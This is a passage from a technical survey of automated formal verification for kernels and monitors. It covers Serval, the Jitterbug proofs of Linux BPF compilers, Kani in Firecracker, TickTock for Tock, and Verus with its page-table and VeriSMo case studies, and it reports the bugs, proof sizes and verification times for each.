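The group ran the LLVM verifier on Keystone's code and found two more bugs, a buffer overflow and a shift by too many bits. Both were in code that three of the monitor's calls could reach, and the developers fixed them. The group did not prove that the code matches the specification, but its work shows that a partial specification can be worth writing for a system that is still changing. The group also used partial specifications to find 15 bugs in the Linux kernel's compilers for BPF, a language for small programs that run inside the kernel.

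During the ports, the group also found two bugs in the processor, a SiFive U54. The first affected large pages, which can be up to 1 GiB. If a large page extended beyond the program's memory region, the processor wrongly blocked access even to addresses inside the region. This bug did not cause a leak, and the group avoided it by using only 4 KiB pages.

The second bug was more dangerous. The processor has performance counters that record events such as elapsed cycles, and a program could use them to learn about other programs. The monitor is supposed to be able to deny access by clearing bits in a control register, but Nelson and Wang found that the U54 still allowed access after they cleared the bits. They changed the monitor to save and restore the counters whenever it switches between programs, so that one program's activity doesn't show up in another's counts.

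A proof could not have exposed this bug, because Serval's interpreter follows the RISC-V manual, under which the counters were inaccessible. Checking the binary removes the software tools from the trusted computing base but leaves the processor in it. The group found the bug only because it ran the monitors on a real chip.

### Which systems fit

The ports worked largely because the two monitors had finite interfaces from the start. CertiKOS has only three calls, which report a process's memory quota, create a process and give up the processor. It has no messages between processes and no way to reclaim memory, so it needs few loops. Komodo does more, but the operating system builds an enclave through separate calls that add threads, page tables and pages of memory. These resemble the small calls that Hyperkernel's designers made by splitting up Unix calls.

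Serval therefore extends Hyperkernel's method to a class of small systems, but not to general kernels. The verified systems include monitors and, according to UNSAT's *Serval* page, a flash translation layer, which lets a computer use flash memory like an ordinary disk.

In 2025, Nelson suggested combining the method with interactive proofs to verify systems outside this class. However, the first obstacle to wider use that Nelson names is that production systems keep changing. A change may require a new specification or even a new verification technique, and most system developers are not experts in either.

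Serval makes some changes easy to re-verify. The specification is separate from the code, and the code contains no annotations, so a developer can rewrite a handler in C and run the proof again. If the handler's behavior and data layout stay the same, the developer may not need to update anything else. But the group verified each monitor as a finished design and didn't measure how much work it would take to maintain the proof through a series of new features.

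The proofs, like Hyperkernel's, assume no interrupts while a handler runs and only a single core, so the monitors put four of the board's five cores to sleep at start-up. Interactive verification had already handled concurrency in 2016, when an extended version of CertiKOS, verified in Coq, became the first concurrent kernel with a proof of functional correctness.

As with Nickel, the proofs don't cover hardware side channels, though the U54 executes instructions in order, which protected it from the then-recent attacks on speculative processors. The ports guarantee less than Hyperkernel does against malicious devices. RISC-V had no IOMMU at the time, so such a device could bypass the memory regions and read or overwrite the monitor's memory directly.

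## Automatic proofs for code in active use, 2020 to 2025

The monitors that the University of Washington group verified with Serval were finished designs. Three other efforts dealt with code that developers were still changing: the Linux kernel's compilers for BPF programs, Amazon's virtual machine monitor Firecracker, and Tock, an operating system for small chips. Each was meant to verify only a small part of the code, one that isolation depends on.

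### Why a compiler bug in Linux breaks isolation

BPF lets users extend the Linux kernel with small programs that filter network traffic, enforce security rules or trace what the system is doing. The programs consist of instructions for an imaginary processor with 64-bit registers. They run inside the kernel, so no page table separates them from the kernel's data. Instead, the kernel analyses each program before running it and rejects any that might divide by zero, loop forever or read an uninitialized register. A just-in-time (JIT) compiler then translates each accepted program into the real processor's instructions.

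The kernel does this safety check before the translation, so if the compiler emits a wrong instruction, the kernel runs a program that differs from the one it checked.

One such bug was in the compiler for 64-bit RISC-V, and UNSAT's guide to the group's tool uses it as an exercise. BPF's 32-bit addition sets the upper half of the 64-bit result to zero, while the RISC-V instruction fills the upper half with copies of the sign bit. The compiler therefore has to emit two more instructions that clear the upper half, and it left them out. Adding 0 to 2³¹ then gave the wrong result:

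```
BPF's definition:   0x0000000080000000   (2³¹)
Compiled code:      0xFFFFFFFF80000000   (−2³¹ as a signed number)
```

If a program used this result as a memory offset, the access would land 4 GiB below the address the kernel had checked.

Such bugs were common. Nelson went through the kernel's history from May 2014 to April 2020 and counted 82 fixed bugs in five of these compilers that had made them emit wrong code.

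The group's first tool for finding these compiler bugs, built with Serval, compared a single BPF instruction with the machine instructions the compiler produced for it. It found 15 new bugs that Linux's large test suite had missed, nine in the RISC-V compiler and six in the 32-bit x86 compiler. But the tool handled only arithmetic and logic instructions without branches, so it couldn't prove a compiler correct.

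### Jitterbug's condition for one instruction

In *Specification and verification in the field*, Nelson, Van Geffen and colleagues (2020) later proved such compilers correct with a framework named Jitterbug. Linux's BPF compilers suit a solver unusually well because they translate one instruction at a time and keep each BPF register in a fixed place. The group could therefore verify them without redesigning the compilers' interface.

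Let s be the state of the imaginary BPF processor, t the state of the real one, and t₀ the real processor's state when the program started. The relation s ~ t means that the BPF registers have the right values in the places where the compiler keeps them. The invariant I(t₀, t) means that the values the program must restore at the end are still safely stored. Slightly simplified, the condition for each BPF instruction is:

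```
if     s ~ t and I(t₀, t)
       the BPF instruction takes s to s′ with events e
then   the emitted machine code takes t to some t′ with the same events e
       s′ ~ t′ and I(t₀, t′)
```

The events are memory accesses and function calls visible to the rest of the system. Jitterbug requires the BPF instruction and the machine code to make the same accesses in the same order. Comparing memory contents wouldn't work, because other programs can change shared memory between two loads.

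The relation covers only registers that the program has initialized. For example, BPF leaves register R1 undefined after a function call, and the 32-bit RISC-V compiler stores the call's return value in the place it otherwise uses for R1. If the relation covered R1 at that point, the proof would fail even though the compiler is correct.

Similar conditions apply to the code that the compiler adds at the start and end of each program. The group used the Lean proof assistant to prove that if all these conditions hold, every compiled program behaves like its BPF original. As with Nickel, the group had to do this induction only once, and the solver checks the separate conditions for each compiler.

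Those checks are harder than Serval's. Serval evaluates fixed machine code on unknown inputs, but Jitterbug first has to evaluate the compiler on a BPF instruction whose registers and constants are unknown, so the resulting machine code contains unknowns too. For example, the 64-bit RISC-V compiler can emit 307 kinds of instruction sequence to load a 64-bit constant, depending on the constant and the register. Jitterbug covers them all in one proof by merging states where paths meet and splitting them again by type of machine instruction.

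Solvers are slow at multiplication and division, so Jitterbug treats these operations as uninterpreted functions. A few axioms, such as x × y = y × x, were enough for all the compilers, and the group also proved the axioms in Lean.

### Six compilers and their bugs

The group wrote a new compiler for 32-bit RISC-V, which Linux lacked, and checked five existing ones. Nelson reports these sizes and times. The times are for one type of BPF instruction on a Core i7-7700K.

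| Compiler | Lines of C | Lines of specification | Median time | Longest time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RISC-V, 32-bit | 1,964 | 336 | 55 s | 401 s |
| RISC-V, 64-bit | 1,862 | 284 | 24 s | 7,542 s |
| Arm, 32-bit | 1,620 | 192 | 99 s | 925 s |
| Arm, 64-bit | 1,025 | 163 | 23 s | 110 s |
| x86, 32-bit | 1,683 | 185 | 109 s | 488 s |
| x86, 64-bit | 1,382 | 182 | 27 s | 170 s |

The slowest check, for the 64-bit constant, covers 307 kinds of sequence and takes over two hours. BPF has 115 types of instruction, so at the average speeds, checking one compiler completely would take very roughly one to four hours of computing time. The checks are independent, so they can run in parallel, and a developer who changes the code for one instruction can check that instruction first.

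Jitterbug exposed 16 more bugs in the existing compilers, and two in a library that other parts of the kernel also use to encode Arm instructions. Many came from quirks of the processor. On 32-bit Arm, an instruction encoded to shift right by the constant 0 actually shifts by 32, so a BPF shift by 0 erased the register instead of leaving it alone. The 32-bit x86 compiler emitted only three bytes of one six-byte instruction, so the processor would have taken the other three from the next instruction and misread everything after it. The range check for distant function calls on 64-bit RISC-V was wrong because of a misconception that the processor manual had contributed to. The manual's editors added a clarification after the group reported the problem.

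To test the specification, the group reviewed the 82 bugs from the kernel's history and judged that it would catch all but two. Both were in the construction of the table that records where the machine code for each BPF instruction begins. Jitterbug assumes that this table is correct.

The proofs also don't cover the kernel's safety check or timing leaks, and a compiler that refused every program would pass. For the five existing compilers, the group left out tail calls, which transfer control from one BPF program to another. According to UNSAT's guide, the tool checks the code at the start and end of a program only for 32-bit RISC-V, and only to a limited extent. The proofs for the other compilers therefore cover individual instructions but not yet whole programs.

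The largest gap is between the verified code and the code in Linux. Jitterbug can't take C as input, so the group translated the existing compilers line by line into Rosette, the language Serval uses. A mistake in that translation could hide a bug. The group wrote the new compiler in a small language inside Rosette, then generated the C from it with an unverified tool.

### Keeping up with kernel developers

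Linux's developers review C code and can't be expected to read proofs, so the group kept the proofs separate from the C code. The new compiler went through five rounds of review from June 2019 to early 2020. During the review, BPF gained a new optimization and reviewers asked the group to reorganize shared code. Automatic proofs let the group make these changes quickly. The specification was also changing. An early version didn't expose two bugs, a limit of 32 tail calls instead of 33 and a misaligned stack, which the group found only when it completed the specification.

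In December 2019 the maintainer of the 64-bit RISC-V compiler submitted patches for longer jumps. The group translated and verified them within days, and they went into Linux with the group's review. Nelson lists 30 of the group's own patches that went into Linux: 4 for the new compiler, 14 with bug fixes and tests, and 12 optimizations.

Some changes took much longer. Support for RISC-V's compressed instructions, which are two bytes long instead of four, took about three weeks to develop and verify because the compiler can choose the short or the long form at every step. The two Arm compilers took a week each to add, and the two x86 compilers took three weeks together, mostly to write models of the processors. All this work took far less time than the group's earlier attempt to build a verified BPF compiler in Coq, which it began in 2015 and suspended two years later.

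These times are for researchers who had built the tool. Linux took over the C code, but the proof stayed in the group's own repository, so developers can now change a compiler without updating the proof. Each change to the C has to be translated by hand first, so the proof won't keep up with changes to the kernel unless somebody keeps doing that work. UNSAT's *Jitterbug* page carries a notice that the university provides it "for historical reference only", but the notice is partly about web accessibility and doesn't show whether anybody still runs the proof.

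### Firecracker checks its proofs on every change

Firecracker runs customers' code in small virtual machines for Amazon services such as AWS Lambda. It is an ordinary Linux process rather than a kernel, and it relies on KVM, the Linux kernel's support for virtual machines. But its job is similar to a kernel's, because it must answer requests from a guest system that may be hostile. Each Firecracker process serves one virtual machine and imitates its network card, disk and other devices (Kani team, 2022).

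Kani checks Rust programs. A developer writes a harness, which looks like a unit test but calls a function with unknown inputs. Kani then unrolls each loop up to a limit, turns the unrolled program into a formula and uses a solver to search for an input that breaks an assertion or causes an error such as an overflow. It also checks whether any loop could run past the limit, and reports that the limit was too low if one could. Otherwise, the result covers every input that the harness allows.

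Engineers from the two projects worked together on harnesses for seven months. According to the Kani team (2023), by August 2023 Firecracker's developers were running 27 harnesses on every code change, which took about 15 minutes. The harnesses covered the rate limiter, which caps how much data a guest can transfer, and parts of VirtIO, the interface through which the guest uses its devices.

AWS reports five bugs in the rate limiter and one in VirtIO, all since fixed. The worst rate limiter bug was a rounding error that let some guests exceed their bandwidth limit by up to 0.01%. The VirtIO bug let a guest place a request queue partly over the memory region for device registers, which crashed Firecracker during startup. These bugs are less serious than a leak between customers, but finding them in code already in production is still useful.

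*Kani* (Delmas, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Firecracker still runs its harnesses on every code change. The paper also uses a function from Firecracker's rate limiter to illustrate a difficulty with bounded proofs. The function finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers with Euclid's algorithm, which needs at most 93 rounds for 64-bit inputs. A loop limit of 94 is therefore enough in principle, but the formula is so large that the check didn't finish within an hour.

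Kani can avoid the unrolling if the developer writes a loop invariant, which is more work than push-button verification would require. Here the invariant is that each round preserves the set of common divisors. The check then takes 0.54 seconds, but it proves only that the result is greater than zero. The invariant also implies that the result divides both inputs, but Z3 can't find the instance of the "for all" that it needs to prove this.

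### What a bounded proof of one component leaves open

Hyperkernel's proof also consists of separate checks of bounded code, but the representation invariant connects them, so together they cover any sequence of calls. Kani harnesses have no such invariant by default. The developer might assume that both inputs to the divisor function are positive, and the proof then doesn't cover a caller that passes zero. An assumption that can never be true makes any assertion pass. Function contracts reduce the problem of uncovered callers, because when Kani uses a verified contract in place of a function, it also checks that the caller meets the contract's conditions. But 27 harnesses for selected functions don't prove that one guest can't reach another's memory.

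Two flaws made public in 2026 show how much code the harnesses can leave unchecked. *CVE-2026-5747*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes one of them, an out-of-bounds memory write in Firecracker's code for presenting VirtIO devices over PCI, a standard hardware connection. A guest user with root privileges could crash Firecracker and might be able to run code on the host. The oldest affected version is 1.13.0, so the flaw probably arrived with newer code. Running existing harnesses on every change checks the functions they call, but a new component goes unchecked until somebody writes a harness for it.

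AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes the other flaw, which was in the "jailer", a companion program that confines each Firecracker process as a second line of defence. An attacker could use a symbolic link, a file that points to another, to overwrite files on the host. Even a complete proof of the monitor would not have excluded this flaw, because the jailer is a separate program.

### Tock and its memory protection

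Tock is an operating system for microcontrollers, which are small chips with little memory. It is used in Google's security chip and Microsoft's Pluton 2 security processor, and Schuermann, Campbell and colleagues (2025) report in *Tock* that it is deployed on 10 million computers. The kernel is written in Rust, but the programs it runs can be written in any language, so it can't rely on Rust's guarantees to confine them.

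These chips have a memory protection unit (MPU) instead of page tables. The MPU lets the running process use a few regions of memory and blocks the rest. The kernel sets the regions each time it switches to a process. Each process has a block of memory that holds its stack, data and heap, followed by a "grant" area where the kernel keeps records about the process. The process must not be able to access the grant area.

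On common Arm chips, the size of a region must be a power of two, and its starting address must be a multiple of its size. The kernel can switch each eighth of a region on or off, but nothing smaller. Suppose a process needs 3,000 bytes and the kernel needs 1,096 for the grant area, 4,096 in all. Tock covers the block with two regions of 2,048 bytes, whose eighths are 256 bytes each. To give the process its 3,000 bytes, it has to switch on 12 of them:

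```
process may access:    0 to 3,072     (12 × 256)
grant area:            3,000 to 4,096
overlap:               3,000 to 3,072
```

The process could then read and overwrite 72 bytes of the kernel's records. Tock's developers had foreseen this kind of overlap and added a check, but it was insufficient.

Rindisbacher, Johnson and colleagues (*TickTock*, 2025) found this bug while trying to prove that Tock isolates its processes. They used Flux, a verifier that extends Rust's types with logical conditions. For example, a programmer can declare a type for ranges whose start is less than their end. Wherever code creates or changes such a range, Flux uses an SMT solver to prove that the condition holds. This is auto-active verification because people also have to annotate the functions.

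### How the proof changed the kernel

At first the team couldn't state the property it wanted, which was that a process's memory and its grant area must not overlap. Tock's allocation function calculated where the process's memory ended and the grant area began, and set up the regions accordingly, but it returned only the start and size of the whole block. Its callers had to recalculate the boundary and could get a different result from the one in the hardware. The team changed the function to return the boundaries, and then wrote the no-overlap condition.

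Flux couldn't prove it. The team spent many hours working out why before finding the flawed check. They repaired it, and Flux confirmed that it was now correct. But the code was still hard to follow because it mixed the kernel's plan for a process's memory with the chip's rules about regions, so the team separated them.

In TickTock, the team's modified version of Tock, the kernel asks the MPU code for enough memory for the process. The MPU code chooses regions that the hardware allows and reports their real extent, and the kernel puts the grant area after them. In the example, the kernel would learn that the process can access 3,072 bytes and would start the grant area beyond that point. The kernel's record of each process's memory has a short invariant:

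```
memory_start ≤ app_break
app_break < kernel_break
kernel_break ≤ memory_start + memory_size
```

Here app_break is the end of the memory the process can use, and kernel_break is the start of the grant area. Further conditions connect these numbers to the bits the kernel writes to the MPU. Only the last part of this proof depends on the type of chip.

The team found seven new bugs, six of which broke isolation. Five were in the MPU code and two were in the code that handles interrupts. In one of the interrupt bugs, Tock started a process without leaving the processor's privileged mode, which let the process bypass the MPU. The bug that didn't break isolation was a subtraction that could go below zero. A malicious process could use it to crash the kernel by asking to grow or shrink its memory with unusual arguments.

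The separation also made the proof faster. Flux took 36 seconds to verify the new design, compared with 5 minutes and 19 seconds for the original, where the allocation function accounted for over 90% of the time. Verifying the interrupt code takes another two and a half minutes. At run time, a round trip from a process to the kernel and back takes 0.3% longer in TickTock than in Tock, but allocating grant memory takes half as long because the kernel no longer recalculates the regions. In one test, TickTock left 5.6% of a process's memory unused, compared with 3.1% in Tock.

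Hyperkernel's designers gave up standard Unix behaviour to make their proof work. The TickTock team changed an internal interface, which probably would have been worth doing even without a proof.

The proof covers isolation between processes and the kernel, not whether the kernel does its job correctly. It does not cover drivers inside the kernel, which Tock relies on Rust to confine. The interrupt proof applies to only one family of Arm chips. It checks the team's Rust model of the assembly code, so the model has to match the real code. Flux assumes that 125 of the project's 2,581 functions are correct without checking them. Fourteen of these state facts that the solvers could not prove, such as that any power of two from 8 upwards is divisible by 8, and the team proved those in Lean.

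The researchers still describe *TickTock* in its PLSysSec repository as a fork, a separate copy of Tock's code. Rindisbacher and colleagues reported the bugs to Tock's developers, but the proof covers the fork, and changes to Tock itself don't have to pass it. Work on verifying Tock itself continues, and the programme of its 2025 meeting includes a talk by Samir Rashid on verifying its timers with Verus.

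### Small proofs and who reruns them

| | BPF compilers | Firecracker | TickTock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Machine code behaves like the BPF instruction | Assertions about selected functions | A process can access only its own memory |
| Unit of checking | One type of instruction | One harness | One function |
| Time | Seconds to two hours per unit | About 15 minutes for 27 harnesses | About 3 minutes for everything |
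| New bugs in existing code | 31, and 2 in a shared library | 6 | 7 |
| Where the proof is | Researchers' repository | The project's own tests | Researchers' fork |

A narrow property suits code that keeps changing because the property itself seldom has to change. The meaning of a BPF addition stays the same when a developer finds a faster way to compile it, and a process must stay out of the grant area however the kernel allocates memory. By contrast, the change that took the seL4 team the most work broke assumptions underlying much of a far more comprehensive proof.

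Dividing the proof into small units also helps, because a failure points to one instruction or function and the developer can recheck only that part. But these proofs rely on unverified assumptions about code outside each unit. Jitterbug assumes that the kernel's safety check is correct, and a Firecracker harness may assume things about its callers.

A fast check doesn't ensure that a proof stays in use. TickTock's check is the fastest of the three and would fit easily into Tock's tests, but only Firecracker's developers are known to run theirs on every change. Firecracker's proofs give the weakest guarantees, but they are the easiest for an ordinary programmer to maintain because a harness is Rust code that looks like a test. Jitterbug gives a much stronger guarantee, but an update may require someone who can translate C into Rosette and, for a new processor feature, extend a formal model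 of the processor.

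## Verus lets Rust's type system do part of the proof, 2021 to 2025

Hyperkernel and Serval need loops with a fixed bound and don't allow recursion, as Brun, Achermann and colleagues (2023) point out in *Beyond isolation*. Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, accepts unbounded loops, recursion and linked structures. But programmers have to write loop invariants, hints and sometimes lemmas, so Verus is auto-active rather than strictly push-button. It limits the solver's work by leaving most reasoning about memory to the Rust compiler, which already checks whether pointers may refer to the same data.

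### Code, specification and proof in one language

Lattuada, Hance and colleagues (2023) introduce Verus with a function that computes the nth Fibonacci number. The specification is a recursive definition, fibo(n), and the executable code is a loop that keeps the last two numbers in variables and adds them to get the next. The programmer gives the loop the invariant that, at position i, the two variables equal fibo(i) and fibo(i − 1).

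Z3 can check that each round preserves this, but it can't show by itself that the 64-bit additions never overflow. The function requires fibo(n) to fit in 64 bits. The earlier numbers then fit too if the sequence never decreases, but proving that takes induction. So the programmer also writes a proof function showing that fibo(i) ≤ fibo(j) whenever i ≤ j. It calls itself on a smaller case, which serves as the induction step.

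Verus has different rules for these three kinds of code:

| | Specification | Proof | Executable |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the example | Defines fibo(n) | Shows that the sequence never decreases | Computes the number in a loop |
| Must terminate | yes | yes | no |
| Must obey Rust's ownership rules | no | yes | yes |
| Part of the compiled program | no | no | yes |

Proof functions in Verus must terminate, because otherwise one could call itself on the same case and make the proof circular. The programmer therefore names a quantity that shrinks with every recursive call. Verus erases specifications and proofs before compilation, so they take no time or memory when the program runs.

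### How ownership shortens the formulas

In Rust, every value has one owner. If a program assigns a list from variable v to variable w, the list moves to w, and the compiler rejects any later use of v. A function can also borrow a value temporarily. At any time, a value can have either any number of borrowers that only read it or a single borrower that may write to it. The compiler's borrow checker enforces these rules.

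Lattuada and colleagues show how this helps a verifier with a function that transfers money between two accounts. Suppose a and b are pointers to the balances, and n is the amount. Without ownership rules, a and b might point to the same account. The verifier then has to treat memory as a function M from addresses to values, and each write creates a new version of M:

```
Without ownership:   M1 = M0, but with M0(a) − n at address a
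                     M2 = M1, but with M1(b) + n at address b
                     so M2(a) = if(a = b, M0(a), M0(a) − n)

With ownership:      a1 = a0 − n
                     b1 = b0 + n
```

The first account should end up with n less, but if a = b, its balance doesn't change. Dafny therefore reports that it can't prove the function correct, and the programmer has to work out why and add the condition a ≠ b. In Rust, the function borrows both accounts for writing, so the compiler rejects a call that passes the same account twice before Verus starts Z3. Verus can then treat the balances as two separate variables. A write gives one variable a new value, and the formula doesn't have to state that everything else stays the same.

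Ownership saves the solver more work as programs grow, because without it a read may depend on every earlier write through any pointer. Verus relies on the borrow checker's result without proving it again in Z3, so the borrow checker is part of the trusted computing base.

### Raw pointers and tracked permissions

Some structures don't fit these rules. In a doubly linked list, two neighbors point to each node, so neither can be its only owner. Rust programmers build such structures with raw pointers in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler doesn't guarantee that every memory access is valid.

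Verus separates a raw pointer from the right to use it. The pointer is just an address, which code can copy freely. The right to use it is a tracked permission, a proof-only object that also records what the memory contains. The borrow checker treats the permission like any other owned value, so code can't copy it. Allocating memory creates a pointer and its only permission. In simplified notation, the main operations are:

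```
write(p, perm, v)   requires:  perm belongs to p
                    result:    perm records the value v

read(p, perm)       requires:  perm belongs to p and records a value
                    result:    that value

free(p, perm)       requires:  perm belongs to p
                    result:    perm no longer exists
```

The following program makes a mistake on its last line:

```
(p, perm) = allocate()     perm records that p is uninitialized
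write(p, perm, 5)          perm records that p holds 5
x = read(p, perm)          x is 5
free(p, perm)              perm is gone
y = read(p, perm)          error
```

The mistake is a use-after-free, a common security bug in which a program reads memory that may already hold someone else's data. The read and write operations only borrow the permission, but free takes ownership of it. The last line uses a permission that the program no longer owns, so the borrow checker reports an error without using Z3.

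Verus's documentation shows an attempt to get around this. The programmer allocates a second pointer, q, frees p, and then tries to read from p with q's permission. The borrow checker accepts the code because q's permission still exists, but Z3 can't prove that the permission belongs to p, so verification fails. Ordinary Rust could offer the same protection only by checking at run time that the pointer and permission match.

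Lattuada and colleagues' doubly linked list keeps the permissions for all its nodes in a proof-only map, so the nodes can point to each other in any pattern. It has 151 lines of executable code and 234 of specification and proof, and Verus checks it in about five seconds.

This method replaces unsafe code instead of verifying it as written. The 2023 version of Verus couldn't verify ordinary unsafe blocks, which made it harder to use for code that communicates with devices through memory. The current documentation also describes a model of Rust's own raw pointers.

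### Verification times and proof sizes

Lattuada, Hance and colleagues (2024), in a second paper named *Verus*, compared the tool with Dafny, with Low\* (a language for verified low-level code, especially cryptography) and with two other Rust verifiers, Creusot and Prusti. They measured how long each tool took to verify two kinds of list:

| Tool | Singly linked list | Doubly linked list |
|---|---:|---:|
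| Verus | 0.66 s | 1.15 s |
| Creusot | 1.88 s | 30.83 s |
| Dafny | 3.83 s | 28.11 s |
| Low\* | 7.16 s | 70.17 s |
| Prusti | 18.80 s | can't express it |

Creusot's time for the singly linked list covers only a partial proof, which a person must then finish. Verus's designers ran these tests themselves, but they took examples from the other tools and checked their changes with those tools' designers.

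In another test, a program repeatedly added items to four lists, and the tools had to show that changing one list didn't affect the others. Each addition increased Verus's time by about 1.6 milliseconds. Dafny's time rose steeply, and Low\* didn't finish with more than one addition. Prusti and Creusot did better than those two, which suggests that Rust's ownership rules help, but their times still grew faster than the number of additions.

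Ownership explains only part of Verus's speed. Prusti, another Rust verifier, makes the solver repeat much of what the Rust compiler has already checked. Verus also leaves irrelevant definitions out of its formulas and tries few instances of each "for all" statement, because too many instances can make the solver time out. The programmer therefore sometimes has to point out the instance a proof needs.

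Lattuada and colleagues also ported two larger systems from Dafny and its variant Linear Dafny, which has simple ownership types. One, IronKV, is a key-value store spread over several machines. The other, NR, is a library that keeps consistent copies of a data structure near different groups of processor cores.

| System and tool | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Time on one core | Size of formulas |
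|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IronKV, Dafny | 1,923 | 8,070 | 445 s | 352 MB |
| IronKV, Verus | 1,533 | 4,509 | 41 s | 17 MB |
| NR, Linear Dafny | 730 | 7,828 | 1,089 s | 2,063 MB |
| NR, Verus | 736 | 5,237 | 17 s | 22 MB |

The proofs became 44% and 33% shorter, though the people who ported them had finished proofs to work from. Verification became 11 and 64 times faster, so they could now recheck all of NR after each edit and see at once whether it had broken a proof elsewhere.

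Most of the reduction in NR's proof came from VerusSync, a new way of describing shared data. NR's threads run at the same time, unlike Hyperkernel's trap handlers. A developer describes the data they share as a state machine and divides its state into tokens, which code must own like tracked permissions. Suppose two variables must always hold the same number. Each has a token, and a thread needs both tokens to change the number, so no thread can change one variable alone. Z3 checks that every step the state machine allows preserves the invariant.

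For some modules, Verus can come close to push-button automation. A programmer can restrict a module to EPR, a logic that has no arithmetic and limits how statements combine "for all" and "there is", and Z3 has a procedure that can always reach an answer for such statements. For example, IronKV's table records which machine stores each range of keys, and proving the operation that reassigns a range first took about 300 lines and several days. After the developers replaced the numerical keys with abstract ones that have only an order, they had to write an invariant, but Z3 checked it without further help. The restriction isn't always worthwhile. For a simple locking protocol, avoiding a 25-line proof took about 100 lines of routine code.

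Unlike Serval, Verus checks source code, so its users have to trust the whole Rust compiler as well as Verus, the solver and the top-level specifications.

### The NrOS page table

NrOS is a research operating system for machines with many cores. Brun and colleagues chose it as the starting point for a fully verified system and began with new page-table code for x86 processors. The code has functions to map a page at a virtual address, unmap it, and look up an address.

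Hyperkernel's proof covers isolation but not the library code that decides where a process's pages go. Brun and colleagues instead proved that memory behaves correctly for a program: a read returns the value last written to that address, mapping a page makes new addresses usable, and unmapping it removes them. They had not yet specified an isolation property.

Their proof combines the code with a model of how the processor walks the page table and caches translations. It shows that the combination refines a simple specification, in which the page table is a single map from virtual addresses to entries. Most of the work went into relating this flat map to the real table, a tree whose entries pack an address and several flags into 64 bits.

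Proofs about such entries need many small facts about bits. For example, if bits 13 to 29 of a word are zero, setting one of the lower 13 bits leaves them zero. Verus normally treats integers as ordinary numbers, which makes claims like this difficult for Z3. The programmer can mark an individual claim so that Z3's bit-vector procedure checks it separately and automatically. The page-table proof uses this option 62 times.

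Brun and colleagues reported a proof-to-code ratio of 10:1 in 2023. The 2024 version had a ratio of 13.3:1, with 5,329 lines of proof for 400 lines of code. It also had 1,117 lines of trusted specification. Lattuada and colleagues suggest that the ratio was high because this was their first large project in Verus and because page tables are complex.

They cite a ratio of only 0.03:1 for Hyperkernel, which seems to exclude its specifications. Even with the specifications included, Hyperkernel's proof is far shorter relative to the kernel's size, partly because its designers removed the kind of code that made this proof long. Atmosphere, a later microkernel verified with Verus, stores the permissions for its page tables in a flatter structure.

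Verus checks the page-table proof in 63 seconds on one core or 34 on eight. The verified code maps pages as fast as an unverified version, but unmapping is much slower because the code also reclaims page-table pages that have become empty. The difference disappears when that feature is turned off. Brun and colleagues also ran the code in NrOS on up to 28 cores, but the proof covers only a single-core processor, so it doesn't rule out errors such as one core using a cached translation after another core has unmapped the page.

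### VeriSMo and the untrusted hypervisor

*VeriSMo* (Zhou, Anjali and colleagues, 2024) uses Verus to verify a security monitor that has to deal with outside interference at any moment. On an ordinary cloud server, the hypervisor, which runs the virtual machines, can read their memory. AMD's SEV-SNP processors prevent this by encrypting the memory of confidential virtual machines. But the guest, the operating system inside the virtual machine, then can't rely on the hypervisor for protection. VeriSMo provides that protection from inside the virtual machine, at a higher privilege level than the guest. It can stop changes to the guest kernel's code, record which software is running and keep encryption keys.

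VeriSMo trusts neither the guest nor the hypervisor. The hypervisor can interrupt it at any time and change which physical memory an address maps to. Hyperkernel's method wouldn't work here because it treats each handler as a single uninterrupted step, so Zhou and colleagues divided the proof into two layers.

The upper layer is a model of the hardware in which VeriSMo, the guest and the hypervisor take steps in any order. The guest and the hypervisor may do anything the hardware allows, but VeriSMo's steps have to meet certain preconditions. Zhou and colleagues proved two properties of this model:

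- Neither the guest nor the hypervisor can read VeriSMo's private data in unencrypted form.
- When VeriSMo reads its private memory, it gets the data it stored there or the read fails.

The lower layer is a proof that the Rust code meets those preconditions, behaves as specified and doesn't reveal secrets through its outputs or its choice of branches. Tracked permissions control access to memory, registers and locks. Each lock holds the permission for the data it protects. A processor core receives the permission when it takes the lock. To release the lock, the core must return the permission, and the proof must show that the data still satisfy their invariant.

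Locks thus offer a way around the ownership problem that helped lead Hyperkernel's designers to abandon Rust.

The proof exposed a serious bug in how VeriSMo handled pages that the guest shared with the hypervisor. A guest and a hypervisor working together could have stolen one of VeriSMo's keys:

1. The guest asks VeriSMo to share page 3 with the hypervisor, and VeriSMo marks the page as no longer private.
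2. The hypervisor changes the mapping so that page 3 refers to the physical memory that holds the key.
3. The guest asks for page 3 to become private again. VeriSMo accepts the page and gives the guest access to it.

The solution to this attack is to erase the page after accepting it and before giving the guest access. The rules for tracked permissions prevent code from passing on a newly accepted page until it has cleared the contents. Encryption wouldn't prevent the attack, because VeriSMo and the guest use the same memory encryption key. Locks wouldn't help either, because the attack doesn't need two requests to overlap.

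AMD's own security module had the same flaw, which AMD fixed after Zhou and colleagues reported it in May 2023. An early version of COCONUT-SVSM, a successor that reused much of AMD's code, also had it. Ordinary tests are unlikely to find the bug because it appears only when a malicious hypervisor cooperates with the guest.

Zhou and colleagues put the ratio of specification and proof to code at about 2:1. Their line counts support this for the lower layer, which has about 10,800 lines of specification and proof for 5,700 of code, excluding macros and outside libraries. Including the 5,400-line hardware model raises the ratio to nearly 3:1, but the model doesn't need to change unless the basic hardware operations do. Even 3:1 is far below the page table's 13.3:1, which excludes specifications. The full check takes about six minutes on a 32-core machine.

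VeriSMo has 32 unsafe blocks, compared with 150 in AMD's module, but the proof also relies on a cryptographic library and the hardware model. Zhou and colleagues wrote the model from AMD's manual and included only the memory and cache operations they considered critical. The hypervisor can still shut VeriSMo down or refuse to run it.

### A bootloader not written for verification

The developers of VeriSMo and of the NrOS page table wrote their code with a proof in mind. Gordon and Weinhold (2025) instead applied Verus to existing code, as they report in *Applying Modern Verification Techniques to a Root-of-Trust Bootloader*. They work on operating systems at the Barkhausen Institut in Dresden and had no verification experience.

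Gordon and Weinhold's bootloader starts a RISC-V system in three stages. Each stage combines its own secret with a fingerprint of the next stage's code to create the next stage's secret. It must then erase its own secret, because a later stage that found it could impersonate the earlier one. Gordon and Weinhold tried to prove only that each stage erases its data.

They added 742 lines to 1,332 lines of existing code, a ratio of 0.56:1. The ratio is low partly because the property is narrow, and they expect it to rise as they prove more. About half of the added lines are assumptions about library code, which Verus doesn't check.

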